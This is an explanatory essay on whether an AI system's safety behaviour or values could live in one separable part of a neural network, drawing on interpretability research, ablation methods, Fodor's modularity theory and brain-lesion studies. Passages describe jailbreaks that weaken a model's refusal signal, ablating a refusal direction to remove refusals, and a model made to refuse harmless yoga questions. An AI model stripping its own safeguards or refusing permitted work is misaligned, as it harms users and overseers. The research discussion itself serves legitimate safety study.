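# Can values or safety behaviour live in a discrete module of a neural network?

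## What would count as a safety module?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts automatically. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of parameters. Developers train these models in safety behaviours, such as declining dangerous requests and being honest with users. The effects of that training end up among the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and algebra. A safety module would instead be one identifiable part of the system that holds its safety behaviour, or its values, while other parts do the rest of the work.

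A separate safety module would have practical advantages, as it already does in other machines. A lift, for example, has an overspeed governor, a small device that trips a brake when the car exceeds a set speed. An inspector can test the governor without understanding the motor, and a mechanic can swap it for a better one. If safety sat in one part of an AI system, developers could likewise inspect, certify and upgrade that part, and protect it from tampering, while leaving the billions of other parameters alone.

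Ordinary language models are far from modular in this sense. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write that developers cannot isolate or update one capability without retraining and redeploying the whole model. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, train separate components for maths, code, tool use and safety, so that a developer can replace one and keep the others. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead give each dangerous capability its own component, which the developer removes for users who should not have it. Others propose making safety a separate component from the start. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, proposes "guardrail objectives" that constrain a planner, and Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, proposes a checker that rejects actions likely to cause harm.

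"Module" here means a part of a system that does a distinguishable job and depends on the rest only through limited connections. This definition doesn't specify how distinguishable the job must be or how limited the connections must be, so two people may disagree about whether a network has a safety module only because they set these thresholds differently. Setting them requires some knowledge of how the networks work.

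### How a language model works

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a score for every token that might come next. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the description of it that most later work on model internals follows. Each layer has an attention step and then a feed-forward block. Each of these reads the token's vector, computes something, and adds its result back:

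new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum is the residual stream.

Attention moves information between tokens. If a user mentions a knife and later asks how to sharpen "it", units called attention heads can copy information about the knife to the position of "it". The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It expands the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to them, and compresses the result back to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the block's neurons, and the list is typically about four times as long as the residual stream vector.

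The residual stream complicates the search for modules because it is a channel shared by all layers. Every later layer can read what an earlier layer writes there, and the information stays until some layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can still write to separate portions of the stream and never interact. The design therefore permits limited connections between parts but does not enforce them.

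Models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and much of a model's safety training happens at this stage. Morrison and colleagues describe the aim of safety training as teaching the model to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. By default, fine-tuning can change any parameter in the network, so the procedure itself gives no reason to expect safety behaviour to be concentrated in one part of it.

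The network described so far is dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every input. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

1. A small component called the router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix W. This gives one score per expert: r = Wx.
2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest.
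3. It converts the surviving scores into positive weights g that add up to 1. The usual method, softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
4. It runs the chosen experts and outputs their weighted sum, y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), which it adds to the residual stream.

With four experts and k = 2, the scores for a token might be 1, 2, −1 and 0. The layer keeps experts 1 and 2, with weights e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27 and e²/(e¹ + e²) = 0.73. If expert 1 outputs the vector (4, 0) and expert 2 outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.27 × (4, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 2) = (1.08, 1.46). Experts 3 and 4 do no computation for this token. Designs vary. Wang and colleagues compute the weights over all the experts before dropping any, which would give 0.24 and 0.64 here, and they add one shared expert that runs on every token.

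The experts are scored again for each token, and each MoE layer has its own router and experts, so even a short sentence passes through many combinations. The experts all read from and write to the same residual stream and share the attention layers, so they are less modular than they look on a diagram. An "expert" also doesn't necessarily specialise in a subject. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, find experts for jobs as narrow as closing brackets in LaTeX.

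Most individual neurons do more than one job. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it tracks) than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones in directions that were not all at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates its neighbours, but this interference does little harm if the neighbours seldom occur together. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower and quantum physics, which few texts involve at once.

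Interference between features has a lower limit when the features far outnumber the dimensions they share. The overlap of two features can be measured by the dot product of their unit vectors, so that 0 means fully separate. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites the result that the largest overlap in a space of m dimensions is then at least about 1/√m, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions. The paper also examines four families of openly available language models and finds strong superposition in all of them.

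Under superposition, the part of a network that carries a behaviour may be a direction, meaning a line in the space of the network's internal activity along which some property varies. Many neurons would each contribute a little to that direction. Superposition also makes it risky to switch off a neuron to affect one feature, because doing so disturbs every other feature that uses the neuron.

### Refusal, the recognition of harm, and values

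"Safety" covers several things that a network could store in different places. For example, refusing a request is separate from recognising that it is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) weaken the model's refusal signal while leaving its recognition of harm largely intact. A model can also refuse a request that it registers as harmless.

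The evidence for the separation comes from a test described in a companion post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. The researchers took a harmless request and appended a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "No" or "Certainly". Without intervention, the model said "No". When the researchers pushed its internal activity along a direction associated with harmfulness, the answer changed to "Certainly". When they pushed along the direction associated with refusal, the answer generally stayed "No". One reader objected that the post counted "No" as a refusal, even though the model was answering the question. The researchers granted that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by prompting refusal-like words. The objection to the word "refusal" seems right to me, but the main contrast still holds, since only the push along the harmfulness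 direction changed the model's verdict on harm.

Values are broader than refusal or the recognition of harmful topics. They are the dispositions that determine what a model favours or avoids across many situations, and refusal is at most one expression of them. Suppose a manager asks a model to summarise a company's results for investors. The request involves no harmful topic and nothing to refuse, but whether the summary mentions the bad quarter depends on the model's values. Even a part that controlled refusal perfectly would not affect that choice.

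### Five tests

The lift governor passes all five of the tests below. For a part of a neural network, each has to be checked separately.

Localization means that a behaviour depends on a small, identifiable part of the network, and it comes in degrees. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four mid-sized language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect, so it was highly concentrated, but nearly half of it lay elsewhere in the network.

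Specificity means that the part does little besides produce the safety behaviour, so changing it doesn't affect other abilities. A small part can easily lack specificity, either because it is a bottleneck that every task passes through or because it is a neuron that represents unrelated features due to superposition.

A part has a causal role in a behaviour if removing the part removes the behaviour, and restoring or activating it brings the behaviour back. A part that is active only on harmful requests can still fail this test, because the model may refuse by some other route. Testing removal alone can mislead. Cutting a radio's power cord stops the music, but the music does not come from the cord. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives an example of activation. Adding the refusal direction to a model's internal activity made it decline to describe the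 health benefits of yoga, on the ground that this could be dangerous.

A part is encapsulated if it uses only a restricted, specifiable body of information to do its job. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this central to his account of modules in the mind. A car's speed governor, for example, uses only the car's speed. A refusal mechanism could strongly affect a model's behaviour without being encapsulated, if it used everything the model had computed about the conversation.

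Separate auditability means that someone can show that the part works correctly without examining the rest of the system. Encapsulation does not guarantee this. Let g be the earlier layers, which turn a request x into a single harm signal z = g(x), and let f be the part that turns z into a decision to refuse or answer. f is perfectly encapsulated, and an auditor could test it on every possible value of z. But safety requires f(g(x)) to be right for every request x, which also depends on g. Further training could make g inaccurate without changing f. The governor avoids this problem because the car's motion drives it mechanically, so a fault in the control electronics cannot corrupt its reading.

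The standard tool for the first three tests is ablation, switching off part of a network to see what changes. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes several methods, including zero ablation, which sets the part's output to zero; mean ablation, which substitutes its average output over many inputs; and resample ablation, which substitutes its output on another input drawn at random. To ablate a direction d of unit length, researchers subtract from each vector h its component along d, leaving h − (h·d)d. The choice of method affects the result, so two teams can ablate the same part and remove different amounts of what it carries. Ahmad and colleagues place the methods on a scale where 1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the reversed signal, and show that zero and mean ablation land at different points on it for different prompts.

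A more serious difficulty is that networks often compensate when a part is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model. The model must complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. It scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and three attention heads help to produce that margin. Removing all three cuts the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. An ablation study that stopped there would have dismissed three heads that matter. It would also have missed the backups, because a fully dormant backup looks irrelevant until the main part is removed.

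Researchers disagree about how networks compensate for a removed part. Gong and colleagues describe backups that removal activates, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts were already counteracting the main one in the intact model, and that removing it only releases them. Either way, a weak ablation effect is poor evidence that a part is idle. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that compensation is usually incomplete, and that a few parts matter so much more than the others that they tend to stand out anyway. Ablation can therefore help find the main carriers of a behaviour, but it is much less useful for certifying that there are no others.

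### An invented example

In a made-up example, a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests and solves 60% of a set of maths problems. Researchers ablate two parts of the model in turn, each holding 1% of its parameters.

| | Harmful requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95% | 60% |
| Part A removed | 20% | 59% |
| Part B removed | 20% | 25% |

A and B look identical if we measure only refusals. Both roughly pass the localization test, because most of the refusals depend on a small part that the researchers can identify. The remaining 20% might persist because a backup produces them, because a third part always contributed, or because the ablation removed only some of the signal.

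Judging by the maths column, Part A passes the specificity test and Part B fails it. A drop of one point could easily be chance, because with 1,000 problems each maths score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Part B's failure also weakens the case that it plays a specific role in refusal, since a model too damaged to follow a maths problem may also be too damaged to notice that a request is dangerous.

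A passes most of the first half of the causal-role test, and B's result is ambiguous for the reason just given. Nobody has run the second half on either part, which would require activating the part and checking whether refusals return. The figures don't show whether either part is encapsulated, because nobody has traced either part's inputs, or whether it can be audited separately. They also don't measure values or the recognition of harm. With A removed, the model might still label every one of those requests as dangerous while complying with it.

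Real results can closely resemble part A. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The refusal rate fell from 0.25 to zero, while the moral judgement score differed by only 0.02. This is good evidence for localization, the removal half of causal role, and specificity with respect to moral judgement. But the model refused only a quarter of the requests to begin with, and an attacker could delete the refusal direction just as cleanly.

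## Does the human mind keep its values in a module?

Samuels (2026), in *Modularity*, traces the practice of dividing the mind into specialised parts, known as faculty psychology, back to Aristotle, whose first list of faculties was nutrition, perception and mind. The faculties on older lists were mostly "horizontal", meaning that each worked across many subjects. A single faculty of judgement, for example, dealt with politics, geology and music. At the end of the eighteenth century, Franz Joseph Gall proposed "vertical" faculties, each with its own subject matter, such as music or mathematics. A moral module would be a vertical faculty whose subject is right and wrong.

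Gall's work also gave rise to phrenology, which read character from the shape of the skull, and faculty psychology lost much of its standing when phrenology did. But critics had a better objection, which was that saying people reason because they have a faculty of reason only redescribes what needs explaining. The claim that people have a moral module is just as empty unless someone can say what information the module uses, where it is, or what a person would lose without it.

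### Fodor's nine marks

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, revived the idea of vertical faculties in cognitive science and started the modern debate. He declined to define "module" strictly, and wrote that when he called a system modular he would always mean "to some interesting extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains the nine features he associated with modules.

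| Mark | Meaning, with an example |
|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever its input appears: English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise |
| Limited central accessibility | The rest of the mind receives the result and not the intermediate steps |
| Fast processing | It takes about half a second or less |
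| Informational encapsulation | It uses only its input and its own store of information |
| Shallow outputs | Its results are cheap to compute and fairly general: "dog", but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It runs on dedicated brain circuitry |
| Specific breakdown patterns | Damage can remove it and spare the rest, as when someone loses only the ability to recognise faces |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a typical schedule, as language does from single words at about 12 months |

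A module needs most of these marks, and encapsulation matters more than the others. The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, so the visual system apparently cannot use that knowledge.

Encapsulation also helps explain several other marks of a module. A system that uses little information can be fast, and its outputs will tend to be shallow. If it has no access to the person's goals, it will run whether or not the person wants it to.

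Domain specificity limits which inputs a system accepts, while encapsulation limits what other information the system can use to process them. A program that accepts only tax returns is domain specific, but it is not encapsulated if it can also read the taxpayer's emails and bank records while it checks a return. Similarly, a moral faculty could deal only with moral questions and still use everything a person knows to answer them.

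### Belief and moral judgement

Fodor thought that the systems for perception and language were modular, but that the central systems we use to decide what to believe and do were not. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out his argument about belief.

1. Central systems settle what a person comes to believe.
2. Any belief may turn out to bear on any other. Fodor's word for this is "isotropic".
3. How well the evidence supports a belief depends on the belief system as a whole. Fodor called this "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine.
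4. An encapsulated system cannot draw on the whole belief system.
5. Modules are encapsulated.
6. Therefore central systems are not modules.

Suppose a burglar alarm goes off next door. Whether you conclude that there is a burglar might depend on knowing that the power failed a minute ago, that the neighbours have a new cat, or that their teenage son forgets the code. Nobody could list all the relevant facts in advance, as step 2 says. For step 3, suppose a burglar and a faulty alarm would explain the noise equally well. One explanation may still be simpler or more plausible, but only in relation to everything else you believe about the street.

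Fodor modelled belief on science, where a finding in botany could in principle bear on astronomy. Ordinary people's beliefs may be less integrated. *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary on his book, objects that Fodor credits his own belief system with an integrity that the commentator could not find in his own. People do hold beliefs that they never compare, and sometimes beliefs that contradict each other. This weakens the analogy with science, but the argument needs only that people can bring beliefs about distant subjects to bear on a question, and they plainly can. Failing to use a relevant belief on some occasion doesn't show that the person couldn't have used it.

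Fodor was pessimistic about research on mental processes that aren't modular. Scientists can study a module in isolation because it behaves much as it does within the whole mind, but they can't isolate a process that may draw on anything in the mind. He proposed, as a mock law, that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

The argument also applies to moral judgement. If a nurse gives an injection and the patient dies, whether the nurse acted wrongly depends on what was in the syringe, what the label said, what the nurse knew about the patient's allergies, and whether the patient had consented. A fact about how a factory prints its labels could reverse the verdict. Moral judgement is isotropic because it relies on ordinary beliefs, which are isotropic.

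Considered moral judgement also seems to be Quinean. Someone who blames a nurse but excuses a pharmacist for the same mistake must find a difference between the two cases or change one of the verdicts. John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. A system with access only to the nurse's case could not make those adjustments. If this is right, considered moral judgement is not encapsulated.

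The argument doesn't cover quick moral reactions, which may behave more like perception. The psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues found in the 1980s that people were reluctant to eat chocolate fudge shaped like dog faeces, though they knew it was fudge. Their disgust persisted despite what they knew, much as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. Some moral revulsion may work the same way, and an encapsulated system could produce it. But people can also decide that their revulsion is misplaced and act against it. So even if a module produced the revulsion, the values people use to judge it would have to be elsewhere.

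### Massive modularity

Many evolutionary psychologists think reasoning and decision-making are modular too, a view called the massive modularity hypothesis. Its defenders include Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers. Cosmides and Tooby argued that our ancestors faced many recurring problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, and that specialised mechanisms solve such problems better than a general one. Natural selection would then have favoured a mind with many specialised parts.

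Their best-known candidate is close to morality. Cosmides (1989) argued that the mind has a mechanism for detecting cheats, meaning people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. The argument draws on a puzzle devised by Peter Wason, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Most people get it wrong when asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that every D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7. Far more people succeed when the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18 and the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". Sperber, who also defends massive modularity, argued with two colleagues in 1995 that people's success depends on which cards the wording makes relevant. Good performance on the beer problem is therefore weak evidence for a cheat-detection mechanism.

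Massive modularity is plausible only with a weaker notion of a module. Carruthers explicitly accepts this, and does not require modules to be encapsulated, fast, significantly innate or limited to shallow outputs. He distinguishes Fodor's encapsulation, under which a system can use no outside information while it works, from a "wide-scope" kind, under which some outside information is unavailable to it. A moral faculty that could consult everything a person knows except, say, the early stages of vision would be encapsulated in the wide-scope sense. Fodor's argument does not apply to modules of this kind, because they are not what he meant by modules.

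Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, go further and base modularity on functional specialisation. They compare mental modules to parts of the body. The skin, liver and eyes are all specialised, but no short list of features describes how they all work. Whether a mental module is automatic or encapsulated would likewise depend on its job. They consider it unhelpful to ask whether a system "is or is not" modular, and would rather ask what it computes.

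Carruthers also has an argument from design. Complex organisms evolve in small steps, so evolution must be able to change one part without wrecking the others, and the mind should therefore consist of separately modifiable parts. The idea owes much to Herbert Simon's essay *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which describes two watchmakers. Each watch has 1,000 pieces, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever a phone call interrupts the work. One watchmaker builds each watch in a single run. The other builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of interruption at each piece, the chance of finishing a ten-piece unit without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, while the chance of finishing all 1,000 pieces in a single run is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

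Simon called the resulting kind of system "nearly decomposable". Interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts, but the parts still affect each other. He gave the example of a building whose rooms have thick walls between them and thin partitions inside. Heat spreads quickly within each room, so each soon reaches a single temperature. The rooms then affect each other slowly, and only through their average temperatures. An engineer can study one room alone over a short period, but over a longer period also needs to know the temperature next door, though not how the heat is distributed there.

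Near decomposability is a more useful standard for values than full encapsulation because it allows some interaction between the parts and depends on how much there is. It still looks hard for human values to meet. A person's values influence choices as they are being made, and how those values apply depends on the details of the situation, so an average of what the rest of the mind is doing would rarely be enough. If a system stored values and changed them slowly, its learning might be nearly decomposable even if its decision-making were not.

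Another problem with the argument from design is that some traits cannot change independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of the number of lungs, which is tied to the mechanisms that make the body symmetrical. Changing the size of one brain area may also require changing others. Even where evolution can modify traits separately, they might be separate in how the organism grows but not in how its mind works. *Evo Devo meets the mind* distinguishes developmental modules from functional and mental ones.

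Defenders of massive modularity also argue that mental systems must have restricted access to information because searching all of it would take too much computation. A mind that held 1,000 beliefs and checked each new one against every possible combination of them would face 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. This rules out exhaustive search, but the mind could avoid such a search through either modules or good shortcuts. A system can have access to all its information without reading all of it, just as a reader who may borrow any book in a large library can use the catalogue to find one.

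Even if massive modularity were true, it would give little support to the idea of a separable moral module, because Carruthers allows modules to share parts and to be spread around the brain. A mind could have a moral module in his sense, yet a surgeon or an inspector might have no way to separate it from the rest of the brain.

### Disputes about the theory

Fodor replied in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He agreed that the kind of computation cognitive scientists understand works on limited, local information. His opponents took this to mean that thought must be modular, but Fodor concluded that much of thought is not that kind of computation, and that nobody yet knows how it works. In a review, Collins accepts the book's general argument with some reservations, and notes that Fodor's earlier book was largely responsible for the popularity of modular theories.

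The same book contains a more specific objection, often called the input problem. A cheat-detecting module has to receive the situations in which someone might cheat, so some other mechanism must pick those out from everything else a person sees and hears. That mechanism has to handle a wider range of situations than the module does, so it is less domain specific. If it is another specialised module, the same problem arises for its own input. Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, quotes Fodor's conclusion: "Mechanisms that operate as modules presuppose mechanisms that don't".

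Barrett and Kurzban reply that a module could have access to most of the information in the mind but process only what arrives in a certain format, so no separate sorter would be needed. This works well when the format is simple. For example, a mechanism for estimating frequencies might respond only to information already expressed as frequencies. It works less well for detecting cheating, because a broken promise and an unpaid fare have no obvious format in common. Some process must first recognise them as the same sort of thing, which is most of the task of detecting cheating.

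Even perception may be less modular than Fodor thought. Jesse Prinz (2006) pointed to the McGurk effect, in which people played the sound "ba" while watching a mouth say "ga" report hearing "da". Vision influences hearing, so hearing alone is not encapsulated. Fodor's defenders can reply that speech perception is one module that uses both senses. Prinz's other example, the restoration of missing sounds, is harder to explain this way, because the meaning of a sentence seems to affect what people hear. If a cough replaces the sound before "eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence mentions an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange.

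Other claims of this kind have held up less well. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who had thrown a light one. When a later study told participants to report only how far away the target looked, the effect disappeared, so effort had apparently changed their judgement but not their vision. Perception may be mostly encapsulated, but if even these cases are hard to settle, a claim that moral judgement is encapsulated needs much stronger evidence than a reaction that is quick and hard to change.

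Annette Karmiloff-Smith rejected the assumption that modules must be innate. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992) she argued that infants start with modest biases towards certain inputs, and that specialised systems form gradually as they learn. Adults with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, often have fairly good language and poor number skills, but she and her colleagues later found that infants with the condition had relatively good number skills and delayed language. The adult pattern had developed over time, so it could not simply be read as one innate module surviving while another was damaged. On her view, people could be born without a moral module and still have one as adults, because upbringing might create it.

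Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, argue that the two sides have misunderstood each other for decades because they describe the mind at different levels. The intentional level describes a person who believes, wants and decides. The functional level describes mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, with no person inside them. The implementational level describes the physical brain. For example, a patient who reports back pain is using the intentional level, a doctor who explains that a nerve is relaying a false signal is using the functional level, and a drug that reduces swelling acts at the implementational level. On their account, Fodor's modules are whatever lies outside the control of a central "I", which makes sense only at the intentional level, while evolutionary psychologists were describing mechanisms at the functional level.

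Egeland rejects this diagnosis, arguing that it rests on false premises, hides real empirical disagreements, and offers too little guidance for avoiding further confusion. He also notes that Fodor seems to work at the functional level in his 2000 book. The input problem supports Egeland here, since it concerns how information gets from one mechanism to another and doesn't involve a central "I". The distinction between levels is still worth keeping because a functional claim, such as "people have a mechanism for judging fairness", doesn't settle where that mechanism is. It could occupy one small area, several scattered ones, or circuits that also do many other things.

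### Candidates for a moral module

John Mikhail and Marc Hauser modelled their proposal on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. People recognise ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar, and Mikhail and Hauser think moral judgement also follows rules that people cannot state. Their main evidence comes from the trolley problem. Most people say a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. Far fewer say someone may push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. Many people give different verdicts in such cases but cannot justify the difference.

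According to Mikhail, the mind first turns the story into a structured description of who did what, what caused what, and which effects were intended. It then applies rules to that description, including one that permits some harms as side effects of pursuing a good aim but forbids the same harms as a means to it. This would explain the two verdicts, because the man's body is the means of stopping the trolley only in the footbridge case.

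The proposal combines two ideas that Fodor had separated in Chomsky's work. A "language organ" can mean a body of information, such as the rules of grammar, or the machinery that uses it. The moral rules might well form a compact and separate body of information. The machinery that describes the situation is less likely to be separate, because working out what someone intended can require any kind of knowledge. If the module began only after the description was complete, it could be encapsulated, but it would contribute less to the moral verdict. Deciding that the man's death was a means, or that a remark counted as a promise, already goes a long way towards that verdict.

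Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed several moral modules instead of one. In a 2007 chapter, they argued that people everywhere are prepared to develop intuitions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They borrowed Sperber's idea of learning modules, which are innate and produce more specific modules as a child grows up in a particular culture.

Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland objected in 2011 that this version of modularity is too weak to explain much. If a module need not be encapsulated or have a fixed place in the brain, and culture can reshape it, it is hard to say what discovery about the brain would count against the theory. They also thought there was little evidence for innateness, since people in different societies face similar problems and could learn similar answers. The objection seems to succeed against the modules, but not against the list of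 five foundations. When Haidt and several colleagues restated the theory in 2013, they said readers could accept it without accepting modularity.

Brain imaging has not found an exclusively moral area either. Liane Young and James Dungan's 2012 review, *Where in the brain is morality? Everywhere and maybe nowhere*, reports that the regions active in moral judgement also handle emotion and reasoning about other people's thoughts. It is unclear whether anything specifically moral remains once these abilities are taken into account. Another review, *How does morality work in the brain?*, describes a region near the front of the brain that takes part in moral judgement, in following social norms and in combining people's intentions with the results of their actions. Imaging can show only that a region is active, so researchers have studied people with damage to that region to find out whether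 moral judgement depends on it.

### Brain damage and moral judgement

Studies of brain damage bear on the tests of localization and specificity, and on the removal half of the causal role test. The most studied region is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead.

Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) compared six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain with 12 people who had damage elsewhere and 12 who had none. Everyone judged 50 short scenarios. Some raised no moral question, some involved impersonal wrongs such as tax fraud, and some required the person to harm somebody directly. The patients differed from both comparison groups only in the hardest of the direct cases, where they were more willing to approve of harming someone to save more people. In one such case, the person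 must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill a whole group in hiding.

This is evidence that the region has a causal role in some moral judgements, but poor evidence that it contains a person's morality, since the patients judged most of the scenarios normally. Where they differed, they favoured saving more lives, which is itself a moral reason. The damage seems to have changed how they weighed one consideration against another. The sample was also small, with only six patients.

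Later work suggests that the region has a broader role. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, reports that these patients tend to judge an action by its outcome and neglect what the person intended. They therefore make unusual judgements about accidents and failed attempts to harm, as well as about extreme dilemmas. *The neurobiology of moral sense* adds that damage early in life can lead to severe antisocial behaviour and to insensitivity to the future consequences of decisions. That insensitivity would affect financial decisions as well as moral ones.

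One explanation is that the damage blunts emotion, so that harming someone directly feels less terrible. The patients do show weaker bodily responses to the extreme dilemmas, measured by the sweat on their skin. But the same patients seem too emotional in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that they rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. The results may not conflict, because the game involved real money and the dilemmas were hypothetical. Seven years after the Koenigs study, Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, still called the region's precise function underspecified.

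Damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its part in memory, can shift moral judgement in the opposite direction from damage to the ventromedial cortex. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave similar dilemmas to patients with hippocampal damage. These patients approved of harming one person to save several less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. This does not show that the hippocampus is a moral module. A shift in moral judgement after ventromedial damage is the same type of evidence, so it cannot establish a moral module there either.

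Perhaps the relevant unit is a network of regions. Ryan Darby and colleagues (2018) examined this using lesion network mapping. They traced each patient's lesion onto a standard brain map, then used scans of healthy people at rest to find other regions whose activity normally rises and falls with that of the damaged spot. Finally, they checked whether lesions in different places shared the same connections, and whether lesions with other effects lacked them.

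The study drew on 40 published cases of people with brain lesions who had committed crimes. In the main group of 17, the criminal behaviour clearly began after the damage. The scans of healthy people came from a database of 1,000, according to the systematic review *Functional and structural lesion network mapping in neurological and psychiatric disorders*. The 17 lesions were in several different places, but all were connected to a common network. *The origins of evil* reports that this network overlapped mainly with areas involved in moral decision-making.

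Darby's result shows looser localization than a module requires. The lesions share a network, but that network was mapped in other people's brains, and its regions also have other functions. *The origins of evil* reanalysed the same 17 lesions using 143 imaging experiments involving more than 5,900 people. For each lesion, it identified the regions that tend to be active together with the damaged area during tasks. The resulting maps overlapped by at most 29.4%, which suggests that the patients' injuries had much less in common than a single shared network would imply.

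Criminal behaviour is also a rough measure of values, because people commit crimes out of impulse, confusion or anger as well as indifference to others. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, published in 2026, found that aggression and criminal behaviour correspond to overlapping but distinct networks. A cluster of 47 patients with lesions connected to the ventromedial cortex contained 25 of the study's 30 cases of reported criminal behaviour. The other 22 patients in the cluster had no reported criminal behaviour. Damage to the network may raise the risk of crime, but it evidently doesn't remove whatever keeps most people from committing crimes.

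### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) adapted a method from brain research, damaging one part at a time to see what stops working, to a computer chip, where they could do it with perfect precision and as often as they liked. They chose the MOS 6502, whose close relative ran the Atari games console, because engineers understand it completely. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and built an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

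Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any of the three games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that one game needs and another doesn't. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors, because the evidence looks excellent on localization, specificity and the removal half of causal role. Jonas and Kording expected the pattern to change if they had tried other games.

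A moral dilemma may resemble a game in this respect. To answer one, a person has to understand a story, imagine the outcome, work out what people intended and compare the options. Damage to any of these abilities could change the answer. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, but a moral question that uses only one mental ability is much harder to design.

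The comparison has limits because brains contain a lot of redundancy and can reorganise after an injury, so losing one neuron rarely matters as much as losing one transistor. Lesions in patients also damage far more than a single component. Jonas and Kording accept that removing something as large as the console's graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labour, but they doubt that this would amount to understanding the system.

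The experiment also suggests that a failed search for modules is weak evidence that there are none. The 6502 has modules, such as registers that store numbers and a unit that does arithmetic, and an engineer can describe what each one does and how it is connected. Knocking out transistors and watching the games did not reveal them. The chip plays Donkey Kong by running a program that it reads from a cartridge, and no transistor on the chip contains that program.

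## Do dense networks divide into modules when trained in the ordinary way?

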